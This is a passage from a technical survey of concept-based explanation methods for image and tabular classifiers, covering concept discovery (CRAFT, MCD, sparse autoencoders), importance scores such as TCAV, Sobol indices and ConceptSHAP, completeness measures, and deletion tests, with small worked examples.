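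Thirty participants viewed one concept from each of ten classes and picked out the intruder among five pictures 88% of the time. This is easier than matching a region to one of five related concepts. More importantly, Graziani and colleagues tested only the top direction for each class. In experiments with MCD, described below, where directions had to be at right angles, one concept per class covered a substantial part of the object and the rest were barely active. SVD may therefore be reasonable for finding a class's leading concept but poor for producing a list of concepts.

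Graziani and colleagues also hid the areas where each concept was strongest. Hiding the top concept clearly harmed performance on about 400 of the 1,000 classes, and hiding the top five did so on 962. Each concept's area was roughly the top fifth of its map, so hiding five could cover most of a photograph. The result therefore has the same weakness as ACE's removal test.

### CRAFT: crops, and a second look at earlier layers

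*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) returned to using pieces of images. It starts with the photographs that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It then takes random rectangular crops and enlarges each to the full input size. Many networks are trained on such crops, so the crops are closer to their training data than a patch surrounded by grey.

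For each crop, CRAFT averages the activations over all positions to get one vector, then factorises the vectors with NMF. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments. They argue that ICE would treat grass at the top and bottom of a picture as separate concepts, whereas averaging removes the location. But ICE uses the same directions at every position, so its factorisation would not cause this problem.

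Finding the best U and W together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But if either table is fixed, finding the other is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also the best solution. NMF algorithms therefore fix W and solve for U, then fix U and solve for W, and repeat until the error stops falling. The result can depend on the starting point. Fel and colleagues saw little variation between runs, but they note that the answer isn't guaranteed to be unique.

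#### Splitting a concept that mixes several things

The last layers of a classifier give photographs of the same class similar activations, which makes the classes easier to separate but can blend different concepts into one. If a concept's crops look like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest weights for it, collects their activations from an earlier layer, and runs NMF again. The new directions are sub-concepts of the original concept.

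Fel and colleagues tested this on 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 who did not. Participants saw five crops and tried to pick the one that showed a different concept from the same class. Using sub-concepts instead of concepts raised the experts' accuracy from 70% to 75%, which could be chance (p = 0.18), and the non-experts' from 61% to 67% (p = 0.043). In another task, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the sub-concept or its parent concept. Both experts and non-experts chose the sub-concept about three times out of four. Splitting concepts into sub-concepts therefore makes the groups of crops look more uniform, but there is weaker evidence that it makes them easier to understand.

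#### Concept maps

Averaging over positions discards information about where a concept appears, so CRAFT has to recover it. An attribution method could do this by measuring how each pixel affects a concept's weight, but most such methods need the derivative of the weight with respect to the pixels. The weight comes from solving an optimisation problem and has no simple formula to differentiate.

CRAFT uses implicit differentiation instead. At the solution, the weights and the activations satisfy a known set of equations, F(U, A) = 0. If the activations change slightly, the weights must change in a way that keeps the equations true:

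∂U/∂A = −(∂F/∂U)⁻¹ (∂F/∂A)

This form is simplified, because the full equations also include W and extra variables that enforce non-negativity. The chain rule then combines the result with the network's derivatives to give the gradient with respect to the pixels.

One of the resulting maps helps explain why a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt, detected on the ground, and ski trousers, detected on the legs of the spacesuit. People in photographs of snow shovels often wear such trousers.

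#### Do the explanations help people?

Fel and colleagues also measured how well people could predict a network's answers to new photographs after studying explanations of its earlier answers. The scores below are relative to those of people who saw no explanations, so 1 means no benefit. The groups that saw CRAFT or ACE explanations each had between 22 and 32 people.

| Task | CRAFT | CRAFT without maps | ACE | Best heat-map method |
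|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Two species of fox | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

ACE has no maps, so the fairest comparison is with CRAFT without maps, which did better than ACE on all three tasks. The large gain came on the husky and wolf task, which was built around a network with a known bias. CRAFT barely beat the best heat maps on the leaf task, and people did worse on the fox task with either concept method than with no explanation.

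As a final check, the researchers ran CRAFT on a network with random weights. The resulting concepts were little more than groups of similar colours, so the more specific concepts in the other experiments depend on what the network had learned.

### Concepts with more than one direction

A single direction may not capture a concept whose appearance varies. For example, tyres seen from the side and from the front might produce activations that fill a plane, and a method that allows only single directions would have to split tyres into two concepts. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) therefore defines a concept as a subspace, which contains every linear combination of a set of directions.

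MCD, the basis of HU-MCD, finds these subspaces with sparse subspace clustering. It expresses each activation vector as a combination of as few other vectors as possible. Those other vectors tend to come from the same subspace, so MCD groups vectors that help to rebuild one another. It then uses PCA to find a set of directions for each group and a standard rule of thumb to choose how many to keep.

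Any activation vector a then splits into one component per concept, plus a remainder that none of the concepts covers:

a = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ + a_rest

If the only layer that follows is linear, the class score is w · a plus a constant, where w contains the weights for the class. The concept contributions w · a₁, w · a₂ and so on, plus the remainder's contribution, add up exactly to w · a. Vielhaben and colleagues call this a completeness guarantee. It would hold even for badly chosen concepts, because the remainder contains whatever they miss.

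MCD's completeness score is more informative. It is 1 − ‖w_rest‖²/‖w‖², where w_rest is the part of w outside all the concepts. Because the score describes the network's weights rather than its accuracy, a network can have a low score and still predict well from the concepts alone if its activations hardly vary outside them.

In a newer version of ResNet50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class to reach a score of 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7 single directions. Most of this difference arises because each MCD concept spans many directions, 44.2 on average, so together the concepts used roughly 210 directions, more than PCA did. MCD's list is much shorter, but each concept is harder to describe, because two photographs can both express it strongly while differing along 44 dimensions.

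This may be why people struggled to match regions to MCD's concepts in Grobrügge and colleagues' study. Vielhaben and colleagues found their concepts easier to tell apart than those from a version of MCD that used k-means, but they judged this by inspecting examples themselves and measuring a geometric distance between subspaces.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes the opposite approach to MCD, using many narrow concepts instead of a few broad ones. It consists of an encoder, which turns an activation vector into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into activations. In a typical design, with a as the activation vector:

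z = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here E and b are the encoder's learned weights and constants, each z is the strength of one feature, and each d is that feature's direction in activation space. The number of features, m, is usually larger than the number of activations. Without further restrictions, so many features could rebuild almost anything without representing anything recognisable. Training therefore adds a penalty for using them:

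‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Training also has to limit the length of the directions, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every z and lengthening every d, without becoming any sparser. Other designs replace the penalty with a rule such as TopK, which keeps the K largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero.

In the police van example, the encoder can calculate the tyre weight by halving the first activation, and the lettering weight is equal to the second activation. The encoder can therefore detect tyres from one activation, even though the tyre direction, (2, 0, 1), involves two. To see what a feature adds to the activations, an analyst needs the decoder, because the encoder shows only how to detect the feature.

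The same example shows a side effect of the penalty. If all directions have length one, rebuilding the mixed patch (2, 1, 2) from the tyre and lettering features requires strengths of √5 and √2, which add up to about 3.65. A third feature in the direction (2, 1, 2) needs a strength of only 3. An autoencoder with spare features can therefore reduce the penalty by learning "tyre below lettering" as a separate feature, although the patch contains only a tyre and lettering. The tyre feature would then stay inactive on a patch that shows a tyre.

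An encoder needs little computation to process a new input because it produces the code in a single calculation, whereas NMF has to solve an optimisation problem each time. But the encoder may produce poor codes for inputs unlike its training data. The number of features also varies greatly between designs. The autoencoder that Fel and colleagues used to illustrate their framework had only ten, which makes it closer to NMF with a learned encoder than to the large dictionaries now common.

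Instability is a bigger concern. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025), small changes in the sparsity setting, the number of features or the random starting point can produce very different sets of features with similar reconstruction errors. The error therefore gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Checking features against known concepts

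Rocchi and colleagues propose judging an SAE by whether it can reproduce concepts that people have labelled. They use the directions in a concept bottleneck model as a partial reference. An SAE should find many concepts that the reference lacks, but if it cannot express those in the reference, its other features are suspect too.

To make the comparison, they define a concept cone as the set of all vectors that a dictionary of directions can produce with weights of zero or more. In the police van example, (2, 1, 2) is in the cone because it equals tyre plus lettering, but (2, −1, 0) is outside because it equals tyre minus lettering, which needs a negative weight. A labelled concept counts as recovered if its direction is in or near the SAE's cone. The idea suits k-means, NMF and SAEs, but not SVD, whose weights can be negative.

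Being inside the cone isn't enough to show that a dictionary has recovered a concept, because a dictionary with one positive and one negative direction for each activation has a cone that contains every vector. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also measure how few features it takes to rebuild each labelled concept and whether those features respond to the same images. In their benchmarks, SAEs matched the labelled concepts best at an intermediate level of sparsity.

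### Dictionaries that do not depend on the model

A concept found in one network's activations has no direct counterpart in another network. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by factorising the inputs instead of the activations. Its method, DictXAI, approximates each input as a sparse weighted sum of dictionary elements, using the same kind of penalty as an SAE but solving for the weights directly. It adds back the difference between the input and this sum, so the model receives exactly the original input. An attribution method can then divide the prediction among the elements.

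The dictionary can come from the data or from prior knowledge. For handwritten digits, Schnake and colleagues learned 800 elements, most of which look like pen strokes, and compared them with about 10,000 Gabor filters, striped patterns with a set position, angle and scale. The learned elements had a mean squared error of 0.017, compared with 0.032 for the filters. But someone has to interpret the learned strokes by eye, while each filter has an exact description. In other fields, the elements can be physical components, such as the spectra of known microbes in a mass spectrometry reading.

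Using one dictionary for several models makes their explanations directly comparable, but the dictionary's elements reflect the data rather than the model. If a network combines many strokes into an internal representation of a loop, DictXAI will list only the strokes, and the reader has to infer the loop. The method works better for signals whose basic parts already have meaning than for photographs, where a tyre can appear in many different arrangements of pixels.

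### Choosing the layer and the number of concepts

Researchers usually factorise the activations of the last layer before the classifier's final linear step. When Fel and colleagues tested four depths in ResNet50, the deepest generally scored best on their measures. Zhang and colleagues give another reason to use this layer. When only averaging and a linear layer follow, a concept has the same effect on the output per unit of weight in every image, whereas at earlier layers the effect depends on the rest of the image.

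When the factorised layer is too deep, a concept's examples have little in common beyond their class. CRAFT's second factorisation directly addresses this. Layers that are too early tend to give colours, edges and simple textures, which may describe the layer accurately but do little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

Reconstruction error cannot settle the number of concepts, because the best achievable error never rises when a method may use more directions. It can show when there are too few, however. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, proved that

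prediction error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where both errors are root-mean-square averages, the prediction error compares the network's outputs before and after the activations are rebuilt, and L is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the activations. If L is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.2, the outputs differ by at most 0.6 on average. That is reassuring if the leading class usually wins by 5, but not if it wins by 0.3. A large reconstruction error doesn't prove that the concepts are inadequate, since the missing part may not affect the output. It is therefore better to measure the change in predictions directly, as ICE does.

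If the factorisation uses too few concepts, predictions change when the network runs on the rebuilt activations, and single concepts cover unrelated things. If it uses too many, some concepts are near-duplicates, some are hardly ever active, and combinations such as "tyre below lettering" get their own directions. Repeating the factorisation on different halves of the data helps to show how many concepts are too many, because directions that appear in only one half are poor candidates for an explanation.

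A number of concepts that works for one network may not suit another, even one with the same architecture. Vielhaben and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet50 that differed only in their training. Five concepts gave a completeness score of 0.89 for the older version and 0.49 for the newer one. Even with 30 concepts, the newer version scored lower than the older one did with three.

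## Measuring how much each concept matters to the prediction

Discovery methods choose concepts that describe a layer's activations well, but a layer can encode information that the rest of the network does not use. Fel and colleagues describe a St Bernard photographed on grass. Grass may help to rebuild the activations and form a coherent concept, even though the network would still recognise the dog without it. In Vielhaben and colleagues' analysis of one police van photograph, the part of the activations outside all the concepts mainly covered the background. This part was slightly active, but was the only one that lowered the class score. Concept importance therefore needs a separate calculation, and the available scores measure different things.

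### Three scores for one photograph

Suppose a factorisation finds four concepts in a photograph of a police van, and the rest of the network computes the class score as

3 × tyres + lettering − grass

where each name stands for the concept's strength, meaning its number in the photograph's code. The fourth concept, road, is the strongest of all but does not appear in the formula.

| Concept | Strength | Derivative of the class score | TCAV score | Gradient × code | Sobol index |
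|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.41 |
| Lettering | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Grass | 3 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 0.41 |
| Road | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TCAV counts only the signs of these derivatives, which are the same for every photograph, so each concept's score is either 0 or 1. TCAV therefore cannot distinguish tyres from lettering. It also cannot distinguish grass, which lowers the class score, from road, which has no effect.

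Gradient times code multiplies each derivative by the concept's strength. In this example, the products add up to the class score of 2. If the derivative changes as the concepts grow stronger, the related method integrated gradients averages it along a path from a starting point, usually with every concept at zero, to the actual strengths.

CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which come from a branch of statistics that traces variation in an output back to its inputs. It multiplies each concept's strength by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the class score Y. After many repetitions, the total Sobol index of concept i is

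Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all random numbers except i's)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance that remains when only concept i's number changes, averaged over the settings of the other concepts. For a sum like the one above, each concept's index is its squared contribution divided by the total of the squares, so the index for tyres is 9/22. Squaring removes the sign, so grass has the same index.

The total index also includes a concept's interactions with other concepts. If the class score were the product of the values for tyres and lettering, each concept would have a total index of 4/7, and the two would add up to more than 1. It is therefore safer to rank concepts by their total indices than to read the indices as percentages.

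Fel and colleagues chose Sobol indices for CRAFT because the derivatives of large networks are noisy, especially in layers far from the output. They compared the Sobol and TCAV rankings on more than 100,000 images by removing and adding concepts in order of importance. The class score changed faster with the Sobol ranking, and this result also held for other kinds of factorisation.

An average over a whole class can hide differences between photographs, so Fel and colleagues also identified the most important concept in each photograph of a class. For "lemon", the most important concept was peel texture in 90% of cases. When it was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. The peel concept also helped explain why the network had mislabelled an orange as "lemon".

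### How much a set of concepts accounts for

Ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still leave out most of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score for the set as a whole:

completeness = (concept-only accuracy − chance accuracy) / (model accuracy − chance accuracy)

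For example, if accuracy is 90% for the model, 74% using the concepts alone and 10% for guessing, completeness is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80. This means the concepts recover 80% of the model's advantage over guessing.

To get the concept-only accuracy, Yeh and colleagues measure how closely the activations for each part of an input match each concept direction, and set small values to zero. They train a decoder, a small network with 500 hidden units, to turn these scores back into activations, which the original network's remaining layers use to make the prediction. The formula uses the best accuracy that any decoder could achieve, so a trained decoder gives only an estimate.

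Both accuracies measure how often predictions match the true labels, so a completeness of 1 doesn't mean that the concepts reproduce the model's behaviour. If the model and the concept-only version are each right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on 20% of inputs.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that the decoder needs no training when there is one yes-or-no concept and the model has two possible outputs. Suppose the concept is present in 40% of inputs, and the model outputs "yes" for 90% of those and "no" for 70% of the rest. The best guess of the model's output from the concept alone is "yes" when the concept is present and "no" otherwise. This guess matches the model 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 78% of the time.

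In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), Yeh and colleagues advise users to label more concepts that might be relevant if completeness is low. When concepts are discovered automatically, the equivalent is to search for more. If completeness is high but the concepts make no sense to people, Yeh and colleagues suggest that the network may be relying on something hard to explain.

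They also used completeness to find concepts by training the directions and the decoder together. An extra term in the objective pulls each direction towards the image patches nearest to it and pushes different directions apart. They tested the method on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. People who looked at the patches for five discovered concepts identified all five relevant shapes, compared with an average of 3.0 for ACE, 3.75 for k-means and 3.9 for PCA. However, only eight people judged each method, and real photographs rarely have such a clear right answer.

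### Dividing completeness between concepts

ConceptSHAP, also from Yeh and colleagues, divides a set's completeness among its concepts using Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing a group's winnings among its members. A concept's value is the completeness it adds, averaged over every order in which the concepts could join the set.

Suppose tyres alone have a completeness of 0.5, lettering alone has 0.4, and the two together have 0.80:

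| Order | Added by tyres | Added by lettering |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres first | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Lettering first | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The averages add up to 0.80, as Shapley values always do. For m concepts, the general formula is

sᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

where η is completeness and the sum covers every set S of the other concepts. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before concept i.

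Only Shapley values divide the total completeness score among the concepts in a way that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, and a concept that never changes the score gets zero. Finally, if one completeness score is a weighted sum of two others, each concept's share of it is the same weighted sum of its shares of those two.

Under these conditions, near-duplicate concepts split their importance between them. If two identical concepts have a completeness of 0.5, whether used alone or together, each gets an importance score of only 0.25. If discovery returns many similar ocean surfaces, their individual scores could be so low that the ocean looks unimportant.

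ConceptSHAP can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. Either concept alone is useless for predicting the label, but together they determine it, so each gets a ConceptSHAP score of 0.5. If the network computes a + b − 2ab, where a and b are 1 or 0, increasing a raises the output when b is absent and lowers it when b is present. Among inputs labelled "yes", a therefore has a TCAV score of 0.5, the same as a random direction.

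An exact calculation needs the completeness of every subset of concepts, so the computation grows quickly with the number of concepts. Yeh and colleagues found 53 concepts in a classifier of 50 animal species. Those concepts have about nine quadrillion subsets, so an analyst has to estimate each concept's importance from a sample of them.

Their experiment on film reviews shows that ConceptSHAP does not measure how strongly a concept pushes an individual prediction. They found four concepts with a total completeness of 0.97, then added phrases typical of each concept to the end of test reviews:

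| Concept | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding phrases (0.516 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct criticism | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| Milder negative wording | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| Comments on the plot | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| Strong praise | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Direct criticism had by far the largest effect on predictions, but milder negative wording had a higher ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps classify weakly negative reviews, which direct criticism misses. The four values should add up to 0.97 but total 0.90. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so small differences between the values are weak evidence that one concept matters more than another.

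### Can a flexible decoder make poor concepts look complete?

The main objection to completeness is that a high score may reflect what the decoder has learned rather than the concepts the network uses. Suppose a network recognises zebras only by their stripes, but zebras in the data always stand on dry grass. A decoder could learn to turn a high grass score into the activations typical of a zebra, and the remaining layers would then predict "zebra". Grass would seem to account for the prediction even though the network does not use it to recognise zebras.

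Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a version of this objection for concept bottleneck models. They considered concept scores that come from k random directions in a layer with d activations. A linear layer trained on those scores can imitate any linear classifier with weights w on the original activations, with an average squared error of at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² when k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

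Here λ is the variance of the activations in the direction where they vary most. The error disappears when k reaches d, because d random directions almost certainly span the whole space, so a linear layer can undo the mixing. In a layer with 2,048 activations, 50 random concepts lower the bound by only 2.4%, and 1,024 halve it. The objection is therefore more serious for large dictionaries, such as those of most sparse autoencoders, than for the short lists NMF usually produces. Even a short random list can give a lower error than the bound suggests if the activations vary mainly in a few directions.

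Yeh and colleagues reply that their decoder has to produce activations that the original network's later layers can use to make the prediction, which ties the score to the model. This limits the decoder but doesn't solve the zebra problem, since the decoder can still learn to produce the activations that lead to the right prediction.

Their experiments are a better defence, because they show that a flexible decoder does not make every set of concepts look complete. On both the artificial images and the animal photographs, concepts from ACE, k-means and PCA were less complete than those from their own method. Completeness also fell sharply when they removed it from their training objective.

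These comparisons are necessary because a high score is hard to interpret by itself. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews, used a decoder of the same size and found a completeness above 0.9 for food, service, ambiance and noise in every model tested. Those are sensible concepts for a review, but we can't tell from the score how much the decoder contributed. An analyst can check by giving the same decoder an equal number of random directions and comparing the two scores on new data.

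Other researchers restrict the decoder or do without it. MCD computes its completeness score directly from the network's weights. Srivastava and colleagues compare bottleneck models that use the same small number of concepts per decision, which makes it harder for random concepts to succeed. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a control for leakage that trains the model on concept labels shuffled between inputs. If the model's predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance.

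### The completeness guarantees of 2026

The framework that Kůr and colleagues published in September 2026 also covers completeness. They define completeness error as the smallest difference from the model's outputs that any function of the concept scores could achieve. Under this definition, a function that matches the model's accuracy but makes different mistakes still differs from the model. One possible function rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and runs the rest of the network on them, so the completeness error cannot exceed the prediction error. The earlier bound on prediction error, L × reconstruction error, therefore applies to completeness error too, and concepts that give a perfect reconstruction are complete.

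The definition allows the most flexible decoder possible, since it can be any function. In a finite dataset, a single meaningless number that differs for every input is therefore enough for zero error, because a function could use it to look up the right output. Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not show that concepts have a meaning people can understand.

They also examined whether the contributions of individual concepts add up to the prediction. They considered three ways of calculating a contribution: adding the concept to a baseline without concepts, removing it from the full set, and multiplying its strength by the derivative. If both the decoder and the rest of the network are linear, apart from constant terms, all three give the same result. The contributions and the baseline then add up exactly to the network's output for the rebuilt activations, though this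 output may differ from the original one.

Kůr and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet50 using five ways of finding concepts, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts each. They fitted everything on half of the images and measured errors on the other half. The main findings were:

- The prediction error was about a quarter of the bound at the layer before the final linear step, and about a tenth just before the network averages over positions. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every error lies in the direction that affects the output most.
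- Training new functions to predict from the concept scores lowered the prediction error by at most about 9%. Extra flexibility therefore helped little here, although better functions may exist.
- With the four linear decoders, the contributions added up almost perfectly to the rebuilt class score. But the rebuilt score differed from the original by about 6 points (root mean square).
- With a nonlinear decoder, the bound on the contributions' error was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, too loose to be useful.

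The third finding matters most to someone reading an explanation. The contributions in a bar chart can add up to a different prediction from the one the model made, so the chart should also show the original class score.

### Deleting and adding concepts

Deletion and insertion tests check whether a ranking of concepts by importance matches the network's behaviour. Fel and colleagues run them on the concept strengths, whereas ACE's version removes pieces of the image. In a deletion test, they set the most important concept's strength to zero, rebuild the activations, record the class score, and continue down the list. The score falls quickly if the ranking is good. An insertion test starts with every strength at zero and adds concepts back in order of importance, so a good ranking makes the score rise quickly. Each test is summarised by the area under the curve of class score against the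 number of concepts removed or added.

Gradient times code, integrated gradients and two methods based on hiding concepts provably give the best possible results at the layer before the final linear step. There the class score is a sum of the concepts' contributions, so removing the concepts with the largest contributions first lowers it fastest. In the police van example, removing tyres lowers the score from 2 to −1, and then removing lettering lowers it to −3. A Sobol ranking would remove grass instead of lettering after tyres, which raises the score back to 2.

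This optimality concerns the test itself, which has a weakness. Deleting something can create an input unlike any the network was trained on, and that alone may change the output. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several attempts to address this problem in tests that alter the input. ROAR retrains the model on the altered inputs. The later ROAD method fills in the missing content instead, because the shape of a deleted area can itself reveal the class.

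Vielhaben and colleagues also use the surrounding image to fill the regions that deletion tests remove. They avoid insertion tests, which start from an almost empty image and would require inventing most of its content.

Editing concept strengths leaves no holes in the picture, but it can still produce impossible activations. In the earlier example, tyres had the direction (2, 0, 1) and a lettering patch had the activations (0, 1, 1). One way to delete tyres is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along the tyre direction. This changes the lettering patch to (−0.4, 1, 0.8), even though it contained no tyre, and ReLU cannot output the negative number. Setting the tyre strength to zero would leave this patch unchanged, but setting every strength to zero gives a vector of zeros that probably matches no real photograph.

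Any deletion causes some damage, so a comparison with random deletions helps to show how much a concept itself matters. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the top concepts with removing the same number of random concepts that also support the prediction. When the concepts are image regions, the random regions should also cover a similar area to the top ones.

A test's results also depend on how it ranks concepts. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, ranks concepts by how much the task score changes when it hides each one, then tests the model by deleting and inserting them in that order. The ranking and the test alter concepts in the same kind of way, so any distortion this causes can affect both.

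An unhelpful explanation can also produce a steep deletion curve. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that a single concept covering the whole object would produce the steepest curve. Such a concept would provide no more information than an ordinary heat map.

### Why one class and not another

The scores so far explain one class at a time, which is of limited help when a network confuses two similar classes. Contrastive concept importance, which Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, introduced in July 2026, explains the difference between two class scores instead. At the layer before the final linear step, a concept's contribution is

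strength × (effect on the first class per unit − effect on the second class per unit)

Suppose one concept adds 3 to the score for "beagle" and 2.8 to the score for "English foxhound", while another adds 1 to "beagle" and nothing to "English foxhound". Subtracting each concept's foxhound contribution from its beagle contribution gives 0.2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second does more to separate the breeds, even though the first matters more to the beagle score. A negative difference means that the concept shifts the prediction towards the foxhound.

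Visser and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet50 with ten NMF concepts per class. One of the beagle concepts strongly favoured the English foxhound, although it would have looked like a beagle feature under an ordinary importance score. Another was important to the beagle class in general but did much less to separate it from the foxhound. Several concepts raised both scores, which may help explain why the network often confuses the two breeds. When the researchers compared beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses less often, more of the same concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

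They then deleted the top two concepts in the contrastive ranking for each of 202 pairs of classes. This changed the difference between the class scores more than deleting random concepts did. It also had more effect than deleting the concepts with the highest ordinary importance, especially when the deleted contrastive concepts favoured the second class.

Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the scores, because NMF loses information when it rebuilds the activations. The direction and ranking of the effects were more reliable, including when the researchers changed the original activations directly. Another limitation is that all ten concepts in the example come from photographs the network labelled "beagle". They may not include a feature that foxhounds have and beagles lack, so the explanation could leave out the main reason for predicting "English foxhound".

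## What can count as a concept in a table

In a photograph, a concept such as a tyre takes up an area that people can point to. A row of a table has no such areas, so researchers have to define a concept in tabular data before they can search for one. Their definitions differ in what they describe (columns, values or whole rows) and in how much human work they require.

A common test case is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), a dataset of 48,842 rows from the 1994 US census. Each row describes one person in 14 columns, and the task is to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. An invented row might look like this:

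| Column | Value | Column | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| age | 23 | education | Some-college |
| workclass | Private | education-num | 10 |
| occupation | Sales | marital-status | Never-married |
| hours-per-week | 20 | relationship | Own-child |
| capital-gain | 0 | sex | Female |
| capital-loss | 0 | race | White |
| fnlwgt | 200,000 | native-country | United-States |

The column "fnlwgt" is a survey weight, and "education-num" is the level of education written as a number.

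### Where ACE breaks down

ACE starts by cutting each photograph into patches of neighbouring pixels. The columns of Adult have no comparable neighbours, because their order is arbitrary. If a piece had to be a block of adjacent columns, there would be 105 possible pieces, and none would contain only age and hours per week, because 11 other columns separate the two in the original file. If a piece can be any set of columns, there are 16,383 possible pieces, and the table's layout gives no reason to prefer one over another.

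When a piece is cut from an image or a row, the rest must be filled in. ACE fills the rest of an image with grey, which Inception-V3 treats as zero. A table has no equivalent, because no occupation is neutral and a capital gain of zero is real information. Copying the missing values from other rows can produce impossible combinations, such as sex Female with relationship Husband.

The clustering step needs a measure of distance. Suppose a second person matches the one above except that she is 63 and works 60 hours a week. The squared distance between them is 40² + 40² = 3,200. A third person matches the first except for a capital gain of $100, so the squared distance is 10,000. On the raw numbers, k-means would treat the $100 as a bigger difference than 40 years of age and 40 hours of work combined. Rescaling the columns avoids this, but the clusters then depend on the scale the analyst chooses.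 Categories are even harder to handle, because the usual coding gives each occupation its own yes-or-no column, which makes sales as far from clerical work as from fishing.

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, add that distances become unstable in tables with many columns, because all rows are roughly equally far apart. They recommend counting two rows as close if the model processes them similarly, much as ACE compares activations instead of pixels. Such distances exist for collections of decision trees, but Karolczak and Stefanowski describe the equivalent for tabular neural networks as future work.

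Even a good cluster is hard to judge. ACE keeps up to 40 patches per concept, and a reader can see at a glance whether they all show tyres. Forty rows of Adult contain 560 values, and the reader has to go through them one by one to find what the rows share. The reader then has to check that the shared values are unusual, since most people in a US census are from the United States anyway. Karolczak and Stefanowski also note that the field lacks tabular datasets with well-defined true concepts, so discovered concepts usually can't be checked against known ones.

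The last obstacle is that many tabular models are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. One tree might add 0.3 to the score if age is under 25 and subtract 0.1 otherwise. Such a model has no layer of activations to cluster or factorise. Derivatives don't help either, because changing the age from 23 to 23.01 has no effect, and the score jumps only at 25.

Switching from boosted trees to a neural network can reduce accuracy. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) compared models on an online retailer's payments, allowing each to wrongly flag 5% of legitimate transactions. Boosted trees caught 68.3% of the frauds, while an ordinary neural network caught 65.6%.

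This obstacle is shrinking, because the strongest tabular models now include neural networks pretrained for use on many different tables. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, every version of the model in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) scores more than 300 Elo points above the best tuned trees and conventional networks. On the usual Elo scale, a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons.

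Such networks do have activations, and some evidence suggests that these contain recognisable information. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) used probes to find regression coefficients and the intermediate results of calculations in the hidden layers of TabPFN, another pre-trained tabular network. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) compared single TabPFN neurons with diagnosis codes from emergency departments and found moderate, statistically significant matches. Both studies looked for things the researchers had chosen beforehand, so they did not discover concepts. Someone who has to explain a boosted-tree model already in use still has no activations to search.

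### One row under five definitions

Researchers have used at least five definitions of a tabular concept. The descriptions below apply them to the 23-year-old, with invented numbers and labels:

| Definition | Description of the row | What people supply | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false condition | "Age under 25" is true | The condition | Whether the model uses it |
| Weighted set of columns | Age 0.6, hours 0.4 | A name, after training | Which values matter |
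| Value-range concept | Age 17–24, hours 1–25 and relationship Own-child | A name, if an algorithm finds the ranges | Patterns that fixed limits cannot express |
| Group of related columns | Work = −0.8 | The grouping | What the number means |
| Expert's category | "Student job" | The category and some labelled rows | Patterns that experts don't know about |

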